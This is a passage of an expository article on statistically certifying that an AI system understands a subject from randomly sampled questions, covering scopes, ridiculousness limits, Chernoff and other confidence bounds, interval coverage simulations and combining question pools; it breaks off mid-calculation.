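# Certifying that an AI system understands a subject from sampled questions

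## What the test is meant to certify

A large language model, a program that learns from text to produce more text, will answer questions on almost any subject. Anyone who wants to rely on those answers needs to know how good they are across the subject, but nearly every subject has far too many questions to check. There are a trillion ways to add two whole numbers below one million, and chemistry and law have no complete list of questions. A tester can therefore ask only a small share of the questions and must infer from the answers how well the model would handle the rest.

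That reasoning works if the questions are chosen at random. A *sample* is the set of questions the tester asks. The draws are *independent* when every question comes from the same random process and no draw changes the chances for the next, as with repeated throws of a die. A tester who hand-picks the questions may learn a lot about those questions, but has no statistical grounds for a claim about the rest.

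A system can score higher by luck on a random sample of questions than it would on the whole subject. If it averages 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 1,000 random questions, its average over the whole subject is probably close to 0.9 but may be lower. A *confidence bound* is a limit on the true value, computed from a sample by a method that is wrong with at most a stated probability. For this case, *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) calculates a lower bound of 0.875, using a method that sets the bound too high in at most 5% of samples. The 5% describes the method, not the probability that this system's true average is below 0.875, which would also depend on how good the system seemed before the test. The *failure probability*, δ, is the highest permitted chance that the test gives a wrong verdict, such as *false certification*, which means passing a system that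 does not meet the criterion.

### Scope, scores and thresholds

Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham, computer scientists at the University of British Columbia and at Stanford, propose a definition of understanding and a test for it, meant for both people and machines. They observe that understanding is always of a particular subject, such as arithmetic, magnetism, or Buddhism. Their definition therefore begins with the *scope*, a set of questions that represents the subject, with a probability for each question.

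The process that generates the questions defines the scope of a subject. The subject's name is not enough, since a tenth-grader and a prize-winning mathematician face different standards for understanding arithmetic. For a simple kind of arithmetic, the process could draw two numbers between 0 and 1,000,000 and then one of the four operations. Questions can have different probabilities, and one may count for more because people ask it often, because it is important or because it is hard. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also want the scope to include natural rephrasings of each question, so that a system cannot pass by fitting itself to one wording.

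A scoring function then gives every pair of question and answer a score from 0 to 1. A score of exactly 0 marks a *ridiculous answer*, one that is absurd rather than just imperfect. "I don't know" is always a possible answer, and its score depends on the question. It gets a low score or 0 when the question is 1 + 1, but a high score when the question is whether P equals NP, the central open problem of complexity theory.

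Two thresholds complete the definition. The *passing grade* is the average score over the whole scope that the system must reach. The *ridiculousness limit* is the highest permitted probability of a ridiculous answer to a randomly drawn question. A system understands the scope, on this definition, if and only if it meets both conditions:

- average score over the scope ≥ passing grade
- probability of a score of 0 ≤ ridiculousness limit

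Leyton-Brown and Shoham give 0.7 and 0.001 as examples. The ridiculousness limit is needed because a high average can hide rare absurd answers. A system that is perfect on 99% of questions and absurd on the other 1% averages 0.99 but still gives about ten absurd answers per thousand questions. If a system's answers vary between runs, the score for each question can be its expected score over runs, without changing the definition.

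A system can average 0.8 by earning 0.8 on every answer, so an average of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the answers are right. The scale also needs at least one grade between ridiculous and perfect. Under right-or-wrong marking, which gives only 1 or 0, every wrong answer would count as ridiculous. With a limit of 0.001 on ridiculous answers, the system would then have to be right at least 99.9% of the time, and the passing grade would have no effect. A tester who wants to reuse questions marked this way must first decide which of the wrong answers are ridiculous.

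### How small the ridiculousness limit should be

A stricter definition would allow no ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham reject it for three reasons. First, no sample could confirm that a system meets it. A system that answers absurdly once in a million questions would get through 10,000 random questions without an absurd answer about 99% of the time, and its record would then be identical to that of a system that never gives one. One absurd answer would disprove a rate of zero, but a tester could prove it only by asking every question in the scope. Second, people credit one another with understanding despite the odd lapse. Third, the language models of 2024 exceeded even the lenient limit. This last reason is the least likely to hold over time, because it depends on how well current models perform.

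One way to choose a value above zero is to start from the number of questions that a system should get through without a ridiculous answer. Let r be the probability of a ridiculous answer to one random question. The chance of avoiding one is 1 − r, and for independent draws the chances multiply, so the chance of a clean run of 100 questions is (1 − r)^100. If the system is to manage such a run at least 95% of the time, then

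(1 − r)^100 ≥ 0.95, which gives r ≤ 1 − 0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.00051.

For 100 questions, Leyton-Brown and Shoham print 0.00052, which is wrong in the last digit. For 1,000 questions, they print 0.000052, but the limit is 0.000051. Dividing the tolerated 5% by the number of questions gives approximately the right limit, which is 0.0005 for 100 questions and about a tenth of that for 1,000.

By the same formula, a system whose rate is exactly 0.001 has a 95% chance of answering 51 questions without an absurdity, about a 90% chance for 100 questions, and only a 37% chance for 1,000. That rate is nearly negligible for a student with an evening's homework, but a busy help desk would see absurd answers regularly.

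In this derivation, 5% is the chance that a system exactly at the limit slips at least once in 100 questions. The failure probability is the chance that the tester misjudges the system. Leyton-Brown and Shoham use the letter δ and the value 0.05 for both, but they are different quantities. A school might accept slips in one out of every twenty runs of 100 questions and still want a much smaller chance of having bought the wrong system.

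### A fixed benchmark and the questions behind it

Published scores for AI systems usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that many testers share. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), which distinguishes two readings of such a score. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those in it.

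Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have nearly the same estimate but very different uncertainty. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions. For benchmark accuracy, the tester has asked every question that counts, so the only uncertainty is whether the system would answer differently on another run. For generalized accuracy, the 200 questions are themselves a sample, and another 200 might have been easier or harder, so the confidence interval around the estimate has to be wider. Keller and colleagues ran 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, including a set of hard science questions called GPQA-Diamond. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, notes that on GPQA-Diamond some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Such a gap in benchmark accuracy would not be enough for a buyer to conclude that the models differ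 in scientific ability.

The announcement also gives an example of differences that a single average hides. A set of the models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, solving word problems about small tables of data and judging whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, the table problems produced more consistent answers when a question was repeated, but performance varied more from question to question. This matters for test design because repeating a question reduces the uncertainty from inconsistent answers, but only new questions reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

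The test is meant to certify generalized accuracy, because the people who rely on the certificate will ask their own questions, few of which will have been on the test. A system that had stored the answers to all 200 benchmark questions would have perfect benchmark accuracy but might answer no other questions correctly.

The scope in the 2024 definition makes this wider universe of questions explicit. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has lost accuracy after optimization, defines accuracy in much the same way, as an expected score over a probability distribution of inputs. It treats the test examples as independent draws from that distribution, which is a modelling assumption. If a benchmark's builders gathered its questions by hand, one can still calculate an interval, but it is unclear which universe of questions the interval describes. For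 a certificate, it is safer to write down the scope first and then draw the questions from it.

### Whether good answers amount to understanding

All this measures how well a system answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham argue that answering well is the same as understanding, though this is disputed. They appeal to Charles Sanders Peirce's pragmatist maxim of 1878, that our conception of a thing's practical effects is the whole of our conception of the thing. Two concepts with the same practical consequences are therefore one concept, and searching inside the system for what understanding "actually is" would add nothing to what its answers already show. They find the rival accounts intuitive but too ill-defined to apply rigorously. *Large Language Models* (2023) contains a related but more modest pragmatist argument. It holds that "real" understanding is as inaccessible in other people as in machines,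 and that we attribute it because doing so helps us predict behaviour and get things done. This supports testing by behaviour without making behaviour the whole of understanding.

Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), writing about language understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, name two rivals to pragmatism. Internalism holds that to understand is to retrieve the right internal representations. Referentialism holds that it is to be in a position to know what would make a sentence true. The chapter is more even-handed than Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest when they describe Potts and colleagues as critics of pragmatism who find the other two positions more definitive. Potts and colleagues count it in pragmatism's favour that it leaves no great conceptual puzzle about how to test. They doubt behavioural tests only on the condition that internalism or referentialism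 is right, in which case a crude system may pass by exploiting gaps in any such test, and a capable one may fail to show its understanding. They also observe that when a system beats a test of understanding, researchers generally conclude that the test was flawed. Perhaps the right test is just hard to write, or perhaps people never had behaviour in mind when they spoke of understanding.

In 2021 this was largely an argument about principle. Researchers have since become much better at tracing what happens inside a model, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) collects the results. In one experiment, a small model learned to do addition that wraps around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. At first it memorized its training examples, scoring 100% on them but low on sums it had not seen. After around 10,000 passes through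 the examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. The researchers found that the model had developed a circuit, a small subnetwork that does a specific job, which represents numbers as rotations of a circle and adds the angles.

Pragmatists and internalists can both use this result. Unseen questions were enough to tell the memorizing model from the calculating one, without anyone looking inside the model. But only 12,769 such sums exist (113 × 113), and a model that had memorized all of them would pass any test sampled from them. A pragmatist should accept that pass, but an internalist will say that the test failed to check for understanding, which was its purpose.

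A larger scope makes a complete table of answers less plausible, but it does not rule out a large collection of shortcuts, which is the harder objection. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models run many mechanisms of uneven quality side by side, and that even broad success in behaviour is not enough to determine whether unifying principles or many shallow rules produced it. Their evidence also counts against relying on mechanisms alone. Researchers studying syllogisms found a circuit that handles logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to content can override it, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are implausible. Someone who examined only that circuit would have overestimated the quality of the model's answers.

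Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, illustrate the objection with a doctor who asks a model about a perplexing case. She cannot tell from the model's 95% score on a diagnosis benchmark whether to trust it in this case. She might look at its record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the cause of the illness, which she is trying to find out. On their view, she needs something inside the model that persists from one case to the next.

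This seems right about the doctor, whatever one thinks understanding is. A certificate concerns a question drawn at random from the scope, but she turned to the model because her case was odd, so her case is not a random draw. It is less certain whether inspecting the model could help her. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) cautions that current techniques for reading internal representations apply under limited conditions and can be unreliable.

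Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, accept that performance matters but reject defining understanding as performance. They suggest that people developed the concept of understanding as a proxy for robust competence, which is laborious to observe directly. We usually see only a little of someone's past performance, often under routine conditions, and signs of understanding help us guess the rest. Equating understanding with competence, they argue, loses a useful distinction between how someone performs and how their mind is organized. A tester can put ten thousand random questions to a machine, which no one would do to a pilot or a doctor. We therefore need the proxy less inside the scope of the test, but just as much as before outside it, under conditions the tester never sampled.

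Chen and colleagues, a group from philosophy, psychology and computer science, classify the positions in this dispute without trying to settle it. In *ability-based* accounts, performance constitutes understanding. In *model-based* accounts, internal representations or algorithms constitute understanding, and performance is only indirect evidence of them. Either kind can add requirements about a system's history or subjective experience. The 2024 definition is ability-based and adds no such requirements.

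The main example has two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP reads the answer from a table of observations, while EQUATION calculates it from Newton's laws, ignoring air friction. On one assessment, LOOK-UP is right 83% of the time and EQUATION 76%. If these are the true averages and the passing grade is 80%, LOOK-UP would reach the grade and EQUATION would not, which many people will find perverse. But the result depends on the scope. If the scope includes times missing from the table, LOOK-UP fails on them, while EQUATION can still calculate an answer. The tester can therefore settle much of the disagreement between the two accounts by choosing a scope that extends well beyond anything a system could have stored.

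Someone who still rejects the definition can drop the word "understands" and keep the rest of the certificate, which states a minimum average score over this scope, a maximum rate of ridiculous answers, and a limit on the chance of false certification. These are claims about performance, and whether they are true doesn't depend on whether the reader is an internalist or a pragmatist. An internalist will treat them as evidence of understanding, to weigh alongside whatever an inspection of the system reveals, while a pragmatist will say they settle the question.

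### Three question pools

Many real scopes are mixtures. Suppose a school wants a certificate for an assistant that will answer questions in arithmetic, chemistry and law. Each subject forms a *question pool*, which is a part of the scope whose questions share a topic or a source. The tester can sample each pool separately. The *pool weight* is a pool's share of the scope, and the weights sum to 1. The school expects 60% of its questions to be arithmetic, 30% chemistry and 10% law, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To draw a question from the scope, the tester picks a pool at random with those probabilities, then a random question from that pool. The passing grade is 0.8, the ridiculousness limit is 0.001 and the failure probability is 0.05.

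The weights decide a great deal. Imagine that the assistant's true average scores are 0.95 in arithmetic, 0.80 in chemistry and 0.30 in law. Over the scope it averages

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.84,

which is above the passing grade in spite of the dismal law score. With equal weights the average would be 0.68 and the assistant would fail. Ridiculous answers behave in the same way. If one law answer in a hundred is absurd and the other pools are free of absurdity, the rate over the scope is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, exactly at the limit. The same one in a hundred in arithmetic alone would give 0.006, six times the limit. A school that cares about law in its own right has to give that pool more weight or set a separate condition for it.

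In practice nobody knows these true averages and rates. The tester has only the scores on the questions that came up in the sample.

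## From a sample of answers to a bound

Suppose for now that the school applies its passing grade of 0.8 and its ridiculousness limit of 0.001 to the arithmetic pool alone. A tester draws 100 arithmetic questions at random, and the assistant averages 0.9. The tester wants a lower confidence bound on the assistant's true average, with a failure probability of 5%.

A lower bound on a system's true average comes from asking how often a weaker system would score as well by luck. If a system with a true average of 0.8 would rarely reach 0.9 on 100 questions, then a score of 0.9 is good evidence of a true average above 0.8. Leyton-Brown and Shoham use the *Chernoff bound*, a standard tool of probability theory, to put an upper limit on the chance of such luck.

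### The Chernoff bound, step by step

The aim is to find an upper bound on the probability that the sample average reaches some value x above the true average μ. *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (Mulzer, 2018) sets out the textbook derivation for yes-or-no outcomes. The derivation has four steps.

For any positive number λ, the total of the n scores is at least nx exactly when e^(λ × total) is at least e^(λnx), so the two events have the same probability. The exponential gives large totals extra weight, which makes the bound in the next step much tighter.

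That step is Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative and has expected value m reaches a level a with probability at most m/a. (If it got there more often, those cases alone would lift the expected value above m.) Writing E for expected value,

P(sample average ≥ x) ≤ E[e^(λ × total)] / e^(λnx).

The questions are independent, so the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. The numerator becomes (E[e^(λs)])^n, where s is the score on one random question. If every score is 0 or 1, E[e^(λs)] equals 1 − μ + μe^λ.

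A bound that holds for right-or-wrong marking also holds when answers can earn partial credit. Garivier and Cappé (2011) prove the lemma behind this in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*. The curve e^(λs) bends upwards, so between s = 0 and s = 1 it never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends. For any scores from 0 to 1 with average μ, E[e^(λs)] is therefore at most 1 − μ + μe^λ, which is the value it takes under right-or-wrong marking with the same average.

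The ceiling is now [(1 − μ + μe^λ) / e^(λx)]^n for every positive λ, and the last step is to choose the λ that makes it smallest. Calculus gives e^λ = x(1 − μ) / (μ(1 − x)). Substituting this yields

P(sample average ≥ x) ≤ e^(−n × d(x, μ)),

where d(x, μ) = x ln(x/μ) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − μ)).

The function d is the *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities x and μ. It is zero when x and μ are equal and grows as they move apart. For x = 0.9 and μ = 0.8 it is 0.0367, so a system with a true average of 0.8 scores 0.9 or more on 100 questions with probability at most e^(−3.67), or about 2.6%. Applying the same argument to the points lost, 1 − s, gives the matching bound on the probability of an unluckily low score.

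### Turning it round: the functions L and U

The tester knows the sample average and wants to know about μ, so the inequality has to run the other way. Setting the ceiling equal to the permitted failure probability δ gives d = ln(1/δ)/n. Leyton-Brown and Shoham define two functions from this:

- L(x, n, δ) = the smallest y between 0 and 1 for which d(x, y) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n
- U(x, n, δ) = the largest such y

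L is a lower confidence bound and U an upper one. L exceeds the true average μ only when the sample average is so far above μ that the Chernoff bound falls below δ, which happens with probability at most δ. The argument doesn't depend on the number of questions in the pool, so a pool of a trillion sums needs no larger a sample than a pool of a million.

No formula gives L or U directly, but a computer can find them easily. As y rises from 0 towards x, d(x, y) falls steadily, so trial and error works for L. For an average of 0.9 on 1,000 questions with δ = 0.05, the allowance is ln(20)/1,000, or 0.0030. At y = 0.85, d is 0.0109, which is over the allowance. At 0.88 it is 0.0020, which is under, and at 0.875 it is 0.00304, which is just over. L is therefore slightly above 0.875. Repeatedly halving the interval gives 0.8752, which is rounded to 0.875 at the start of the report.

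Leyton-Brown and Shoham tabulate the results for two sample averages. They use δ = 0.05 for the lower bounds and 0.025 for the upper bounds, because a verdict of failure can rest on either of the two conditions and so can be wrong in two ways.

| Questions | Average 0.9: lower | Average 0.9: upper | Average 0.5: lower | Average 0.5: upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.811 | 0.962 | 0.379 | 0.633 |
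| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.924 | 0.461 | 0.543 |
| 10,000 | 0.892 | 0.908 | 0.488 | 0.514 |

The bounds are tighter around 0.9 than around 0.5 because scores with an average close to 1 have little room to vary, and relative entropy reflects this.

A system passes the test if the lower bound on its average score is at least the passing grade and the upper bound on its rate of ridiculous answers is at most the ridiculousness limit. It fails if the upper bound on its average score is below the passing grade, or if the lower bound on its rate of ridiculous answers is above the limit. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the tester needs a larger sample or a larger δ.

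The number of questions needed to certify a system depends almost entirely on the margin between its average score and the passing grade. With a passing grade of 0.8, a system that averages 0.9 needs 82 questions, one that averages 0.84 needs 568, and one that averages 0.82 needs 2,335. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of questions, so certifying a system barely above the passing grade may never be worth the effort.

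### A run with no ridiculous answers

For the other condition the tester records a 1 for each ridiculous answer and a 0 for everything else, and wants an upper bound on the true rate. The case that matters most is a clean run, with no ridiculous answers in n questions. The sample rate is then 0, and d(0, y) reduces to −ln(1 − y). Setting this equal to ln(1/δ)/n gives

upper bound = 1 − δ^(1/n).

The same formula follows without the Chernoff bound. A system with ridiculous rate r gives no ridiculous answers to n questions with probability (1 − r)^n. The largest r for which that probability is at least δ is 1 − δ^(1/n). So the Chernoff bound equals the exact binomial bound in this case.

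To get the error bound down to a limit R, the tester needs n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − R) clean answers. With δ = 0.05 and R = 0.001, that is 2,995. The stricter limit derived earlier from a 95% chance of 100 clean answers in a row, about 0.000513, takes 5,841. For δ = 0.05, dividing 3 by the limit gives the sample size closely enough for planning, since ln(20) is almost 3.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest, as a rule of thumb, 1,000 questions to estimate the average score and 10,000 to estimate the rate of ridiculous answers. They estimate that human grading costs $5 to $50 per answer, so at $10 each, grading 10,000 answers costs $100,000. Under the formula, 2,995 questions are enough for the school's limit of 0.001 if none of the answers is ridiculous, and grading them costs about $30,000.

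A vendor's good system may well fail the test, because the failure probability only limits the school's risk of accepting a bad one. A system whose true rate of ridiculous answers is 0.0001, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of giving at least one in 2,995 answers. At half the limit, 0.0005, the chance is 78%.

If one answer in 3,000 is ridiculous, the exact upper bound on the rate of ridiculous answers is about 0.0016 and the Chernoff bound is about 0.0019, both well over 0.001. The exact bound is the rate at which a system would have only a 5% chance of giving at most one ridiculous answer in 3,000. The Chernoff bound is no longer exact, because Markov's inequality now overstates the probability it limits.

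A tester who expects an occasional slip can plan for it. Under the exact bound, about 4,740 questions with at most one ridiculous answer also meet the limit of 0.001. A system with a true rate of 0.0001 passes that test 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the test that requires 2,995 questions with no ridiculous answers. The tester has to choose between the two tests before asking the first question, because adding 1,740 questions after a slip among the first 3,000 is a different procedure with a larger chance of error.

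If 1% of a system's answers are ridiculous, the lower bound on the rate of such answers is only 0.00009 after 100 questions, and the test can't yet pass or fail the system. After 1,000 questions the lower bound is 0.0037, well above the limit, so the system fails.

### Hoeffding's inequality and a missing factor of 2

A tester who would rather not compute L and U numerically can use Hoeffding's inequality, which fits on one line:

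lower bound = sample average − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The upper bound adds the same amount. *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (Gerbessiotis, 2025) derives it. The argument begins like Chernoff's but replaces the expected value E[e^(λ(s − μ))] with a cruder upper limit, e^(λ²/8), which holds for any μ. The best choice of λ is then 4(x − μ), and the ceiling becomes e^(−2n(x − μ)²). MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* has the same factor of 2 in the exponent for bounded variables in general.

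In their appendix, Leyton-Brown and Shoham write Hoeffding's inequality with √(ln(1/δ)/n) where it should have √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Their bound is still valid, but it is wider than necessary and doubles every sample size they infer from it. They conclude that showing a ridiculous rate below 0.00052 would take over ten million clean answers, when the correct figure is about 5.5 million.

Their conclusion still holds by a wide margin, because the Chernoff bound requires only 5,760 clean answers for the same limit. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the variation of an event that happens half the time, which is far greater than that of an event that happens once in a thousand questions. For the school's limit of 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 million clean answers instead of 2,995.

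The correction matters more for average scores. At an average of 0.5 on 1,000 questions, the paper's printed Hoeffding bound is 0.445, compared with 0.461 for Chernoff. Restoring the missing factor raises the Hoeffding bound to 0.461, so the error accounts for the whole difference. At an average of 0.9 on 100 questions, the corrected Hoeffding bound is still lower, at 0.778 compared with 0.811 for Chernoff, so only the Chernoff bound would certify the system if the passing grade were 0.8.

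### Which intervals carry a guarantee

Most published error bars use the *normal approximation*, also known as the Wald interval, rather than either of these methods. It takes the sample rate p and adds or subtracts z√(p(1 − p)/n), where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% error. The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples, because the average of independent draws follows a bell curve more closely as the sample grows, but the theorem gives no sample size at which the approximation is close enough.

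The *Clopper–Pearson* interval, often called exact, is computed directly from binomial probabilities. Its upper bound is the largest rate at which a count as low as the observed one still has probability at least δ, and its lower bound is defined symmetrically. Garivier and Cappé note that for yes-or-no data no other upper bound with the same guarantee is smaller. The guarantee requires yes-or-no outcomes, so for an average of graded scores the tester has to go back to the Chernoff bound.

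The *Wilson* interval repairs the normal approximation. The ordinary version estimates the spread from the sample rate, which is a poor guide when that rate is near 0 or 1. Wilson's version asks which true rates would put the observed rate within z standard errors, with the standard error computed from the true rate. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

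A *Bayesian* interval comes from updating a prior, which is a probability distribution over the true rate before the test. If the prior is uniform and the sample has k successes and m failures, the updated distribution is Beta(k + 1, m + 1), and the bound is one of its percentiles. Unlike a confidence bound, this bound gives a probability statement about the particular system's true rate, but the probability depends on the prior.

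The table applies all six methods to the same three samples, with a one-sided error of 5% throughout.

| Method | 90 of 100 right: lower bound | 0 of 3,000 ridiculous: upper bound | 1 of 3,000 ridiculous: upper bound | Guaranteed error of at most 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.836 | 0.00100 | 0.00158 | Yes, for yes-or-no outcomes |
| Chernoff | 0.811 | 0.00100 | 0.00191 | Yes, for any scores from 0 to 1 |
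| Hoeffding | 0.778 | 0.0223 | 0.0227 | Yes, for any scores from 0 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.840 | 0.00090 | 0.00149 | No |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.838 | 0.00100 | 0.00158 | Only on average over the prior |
| Normal approximation | 0.851 | 0 | 0.00088 | No |

The normal approximation in the bottom row understates the risk. After any run without a ridiculous answer, even a run of ten questions, it puts the upper bound on the ridiculous rate at exactly zero. After one ridiculous answer in 3,000, it gives a bound of 0.00088, and the assistant would still pass. A system with a true rate just over 0.001 gives at most one ridiculous answer in 3,000 about 20% of the time, so a tester who relies on this interval would report a 5% risk of false certification when the actual risk is about 20%.

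Other popular methods also fail when the sample is all zeros. The *bootstrap* draws new samples from the observed answers and measures how much the result varies, but resampling zeros yields only zeros. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, notes that ordinary bootstrap intervals and those based on Student's t distribution can collapse to [0, 0] in this case. Intervals that use the known range of the scores keep some width.

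Wilson's interval is far better, but its upper bound can be too low more often than it should be. The formula requires only 2,703 answers without an error to put the bound on the error rate below 0.001. A system whose error rate is 0.001 has a 6.7% chance of answering that many questions without an error, which is more than the permitted 5%. This small excess would hardly matter in a research paper, but a certificate's failure probability should not exceed the 5% it states.

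The Bayesian bound with a uniform prior is almost the same as the exact one here, but a different prior would change it. If the vendor persuades the tester to adopt a prior equivalent to 998 earlier clean answers, the tester needs only 1,996 more to reach the limit of 0.001, instead of the 2,994 required with the uniform prior. This is reasonable if those earlier answers exist and came from the same pool. But if they stand for a general impression that modern systems are reliable, the certificate depends partly on that impression.

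For a certificate, it is therefore sensible to use Clopper–Pearson for ridiculous answers and Chernoff for graded averages. Standard software returns two-sided intervals, and a 95% interval puts 2.5% of the error on each side. A tester who reads its upper end as a one-sided 5% bound will think 3,688 clean answers are necessary. The upper end of a 90% interval gives the correct one-sided 5% bound.

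### How the intervals behave in simulations

A guarantee limits the error in the worst case, and a method without one may still do well in ordinary use. The way to check is to simulate data with a known true rate and count how often the interval contains it. That proportion is the interval's *coverage*. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, did this on a large scale for language-model tests. (CLT is the central limit theorem.)

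The simulation drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each one, it generated 200 sets of right-or-wrong answers at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated tests. It then built intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. The whole procedure was repeated with five random seeds.

At 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was worse in smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals, with 10,000 resamples each, also fell short of their stated level. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to it even in small samples, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

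The Bayesian intervals had an advantage because the analysis used the same uniform prior that generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues tested how much this mattered by drawing the true accuracies from distributions concentrated in turn around 50%, near the top of the scale and near the bottom. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide at small sample sizes, but this problem diminished fairly quickly as the samples grew. The normal approximation also failed on real results. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some of its intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

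*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) plots coverage against the true rate and the sample size. Coverage was consistently below 95% for the normal approximation and almost always above it for Clopper–Pearson. Wilson coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, but it fell to 89% at its lowest, with 11 questions and a true rate of 0.95. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing agents that operate computers, adopts Wilson intervals on the grounds that they are nearly accurate with as few as three runs. That description is fair for most rates but not all, as the drop to 89% shows.

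None of this is a reason to use the Wilson interval for the ridiculousness limit, because coverage averaged over uniformly drawn accuracies is almost no guide to coverage at rates around one in a thousand. Among 100 values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, there is only about a 10% chance that any lies below 0.001. At a rate of 0.001, the normal approximation covers the true rate far less often than its average of 92.5%. About 90% of samples of 100 questions contain no ridiculous answer, and the interval is then the single point zero, which excludes the true rate.

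Bowyer and colleagues also had a different purpose. A researcher who wants error bars on a chart is equally unhappy with bars that are too short or too long. For a certificate, it is better to be slightly too cautious, which only requires a few more questions, than slightly too generous, which breaks the stated guarantee. In the table, the exact bound for 90 right answers out of 100 is only 0.004 below Wilson's, so the extra caution makes little difference here.

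Few benchmark papers use any of these methods. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count of more than 400 published benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, based on simulations of such tests. The paper's software prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

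All these simulated intervals are for questions drawn independently. Related questions, such as several about one passage of text, need separate treatment.

### Bounds that look inside the model

Sampling reveals very rare events slowly, and a tester with access to the model's internals can learn some things faster. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. Sampling with Clopper–Pearson gives a valid confidence interval, but its lower end is zero when the sample contains no harmful response.

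Their alternative relies on how a language model generates text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and then draws one at random. The possible responses form a branching tree, and the probability of any response is the product of the probabilities along its branch. If the tester finds some harmful branches and adds up their probabilities, the total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, because any harmful branches not yet found can only add to it. This bound holds with certainty, provided the responses are correctly labelled as harmful or not.

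Harmful branches are hard to find because the tree is far too large to search in full. Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, for 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that tends to correlate with harm, and the search first explores branches that are both probable and aligned with that direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less harm and the bound is weaker, but still valid.

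To use the method, a tester must be able to read the model's next-token probabilities and internal activations, not just send questions and receive answers. The tester also needs an oracle that labels any partial response as harmful or harmless, which may be a person, a trained classifier or a list of words. Finally, the method assumes that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. This is plausible for dangerous instructions but less so for ridiculous answers, since a model may begin with an absurd claim and then correct it.

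The experiments used three fairly small open models, Phi-4 and two versions of Llama 3, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. Plain sampling found no harmful responses, so its lower bound was always zero, and its upper bounds ranged from 0.038 to 0.284. The tree search gave lower bounds above zero in nearly every setting, but the highest was about 1.3 in a million, and some were below 10^−20. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, changed the bounds by many orders of magnitude, so a certificate for a model should state the temperature of the test.

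A lower bound of this kind can only count against the assistant. It would justify a failing verdict if it rose above the school's ridiculousness limit of 0.001, but the highest one in these experiments is about 750 times smaller than that. It also concerns repeated answers to a single prompt, while the school's limit concerns a random question from the pool. Nazeri and colleagues leave the extension to distributions of prompts for future work. To pass the assistant, the tester still needs an upper bound, which still takes about 3,000 clean answers.

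## Combining scores from several question pools

The school wants one verdict on its assistant, but the scope has three pools, and a tester who samples them separately gets three sets of scores. Let w_k be the weight of pool k, μ_k the assistant's true average score in that pool and r_k its true rate of ridiculous answers there. Since a random question from the scope comes from pool k with probability w_k, its expected score is the weighted average of the expected scores in the pools, and the chance of a ridiculous answer follows the same rule. With K pools,

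- true average over the scope: μ = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + w_Kμ_K
- true rate of ridiculous answers: r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_Kr_K

*Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) starts from the same identity for any population divided into *strata*, the statistical term for pools. The identity is exact, and it applies here because both of the school's conditions concern averages. Medians have no such identity, so the medians of the three pools would not determine the median of the scope.

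The tester knows only the sample averages, which take the place of the true ones in the formula. Suppose the assistant averages 0.95 in arithmetic, 0.85 in chemistry and 0.60 in law. The estimate for the scope is

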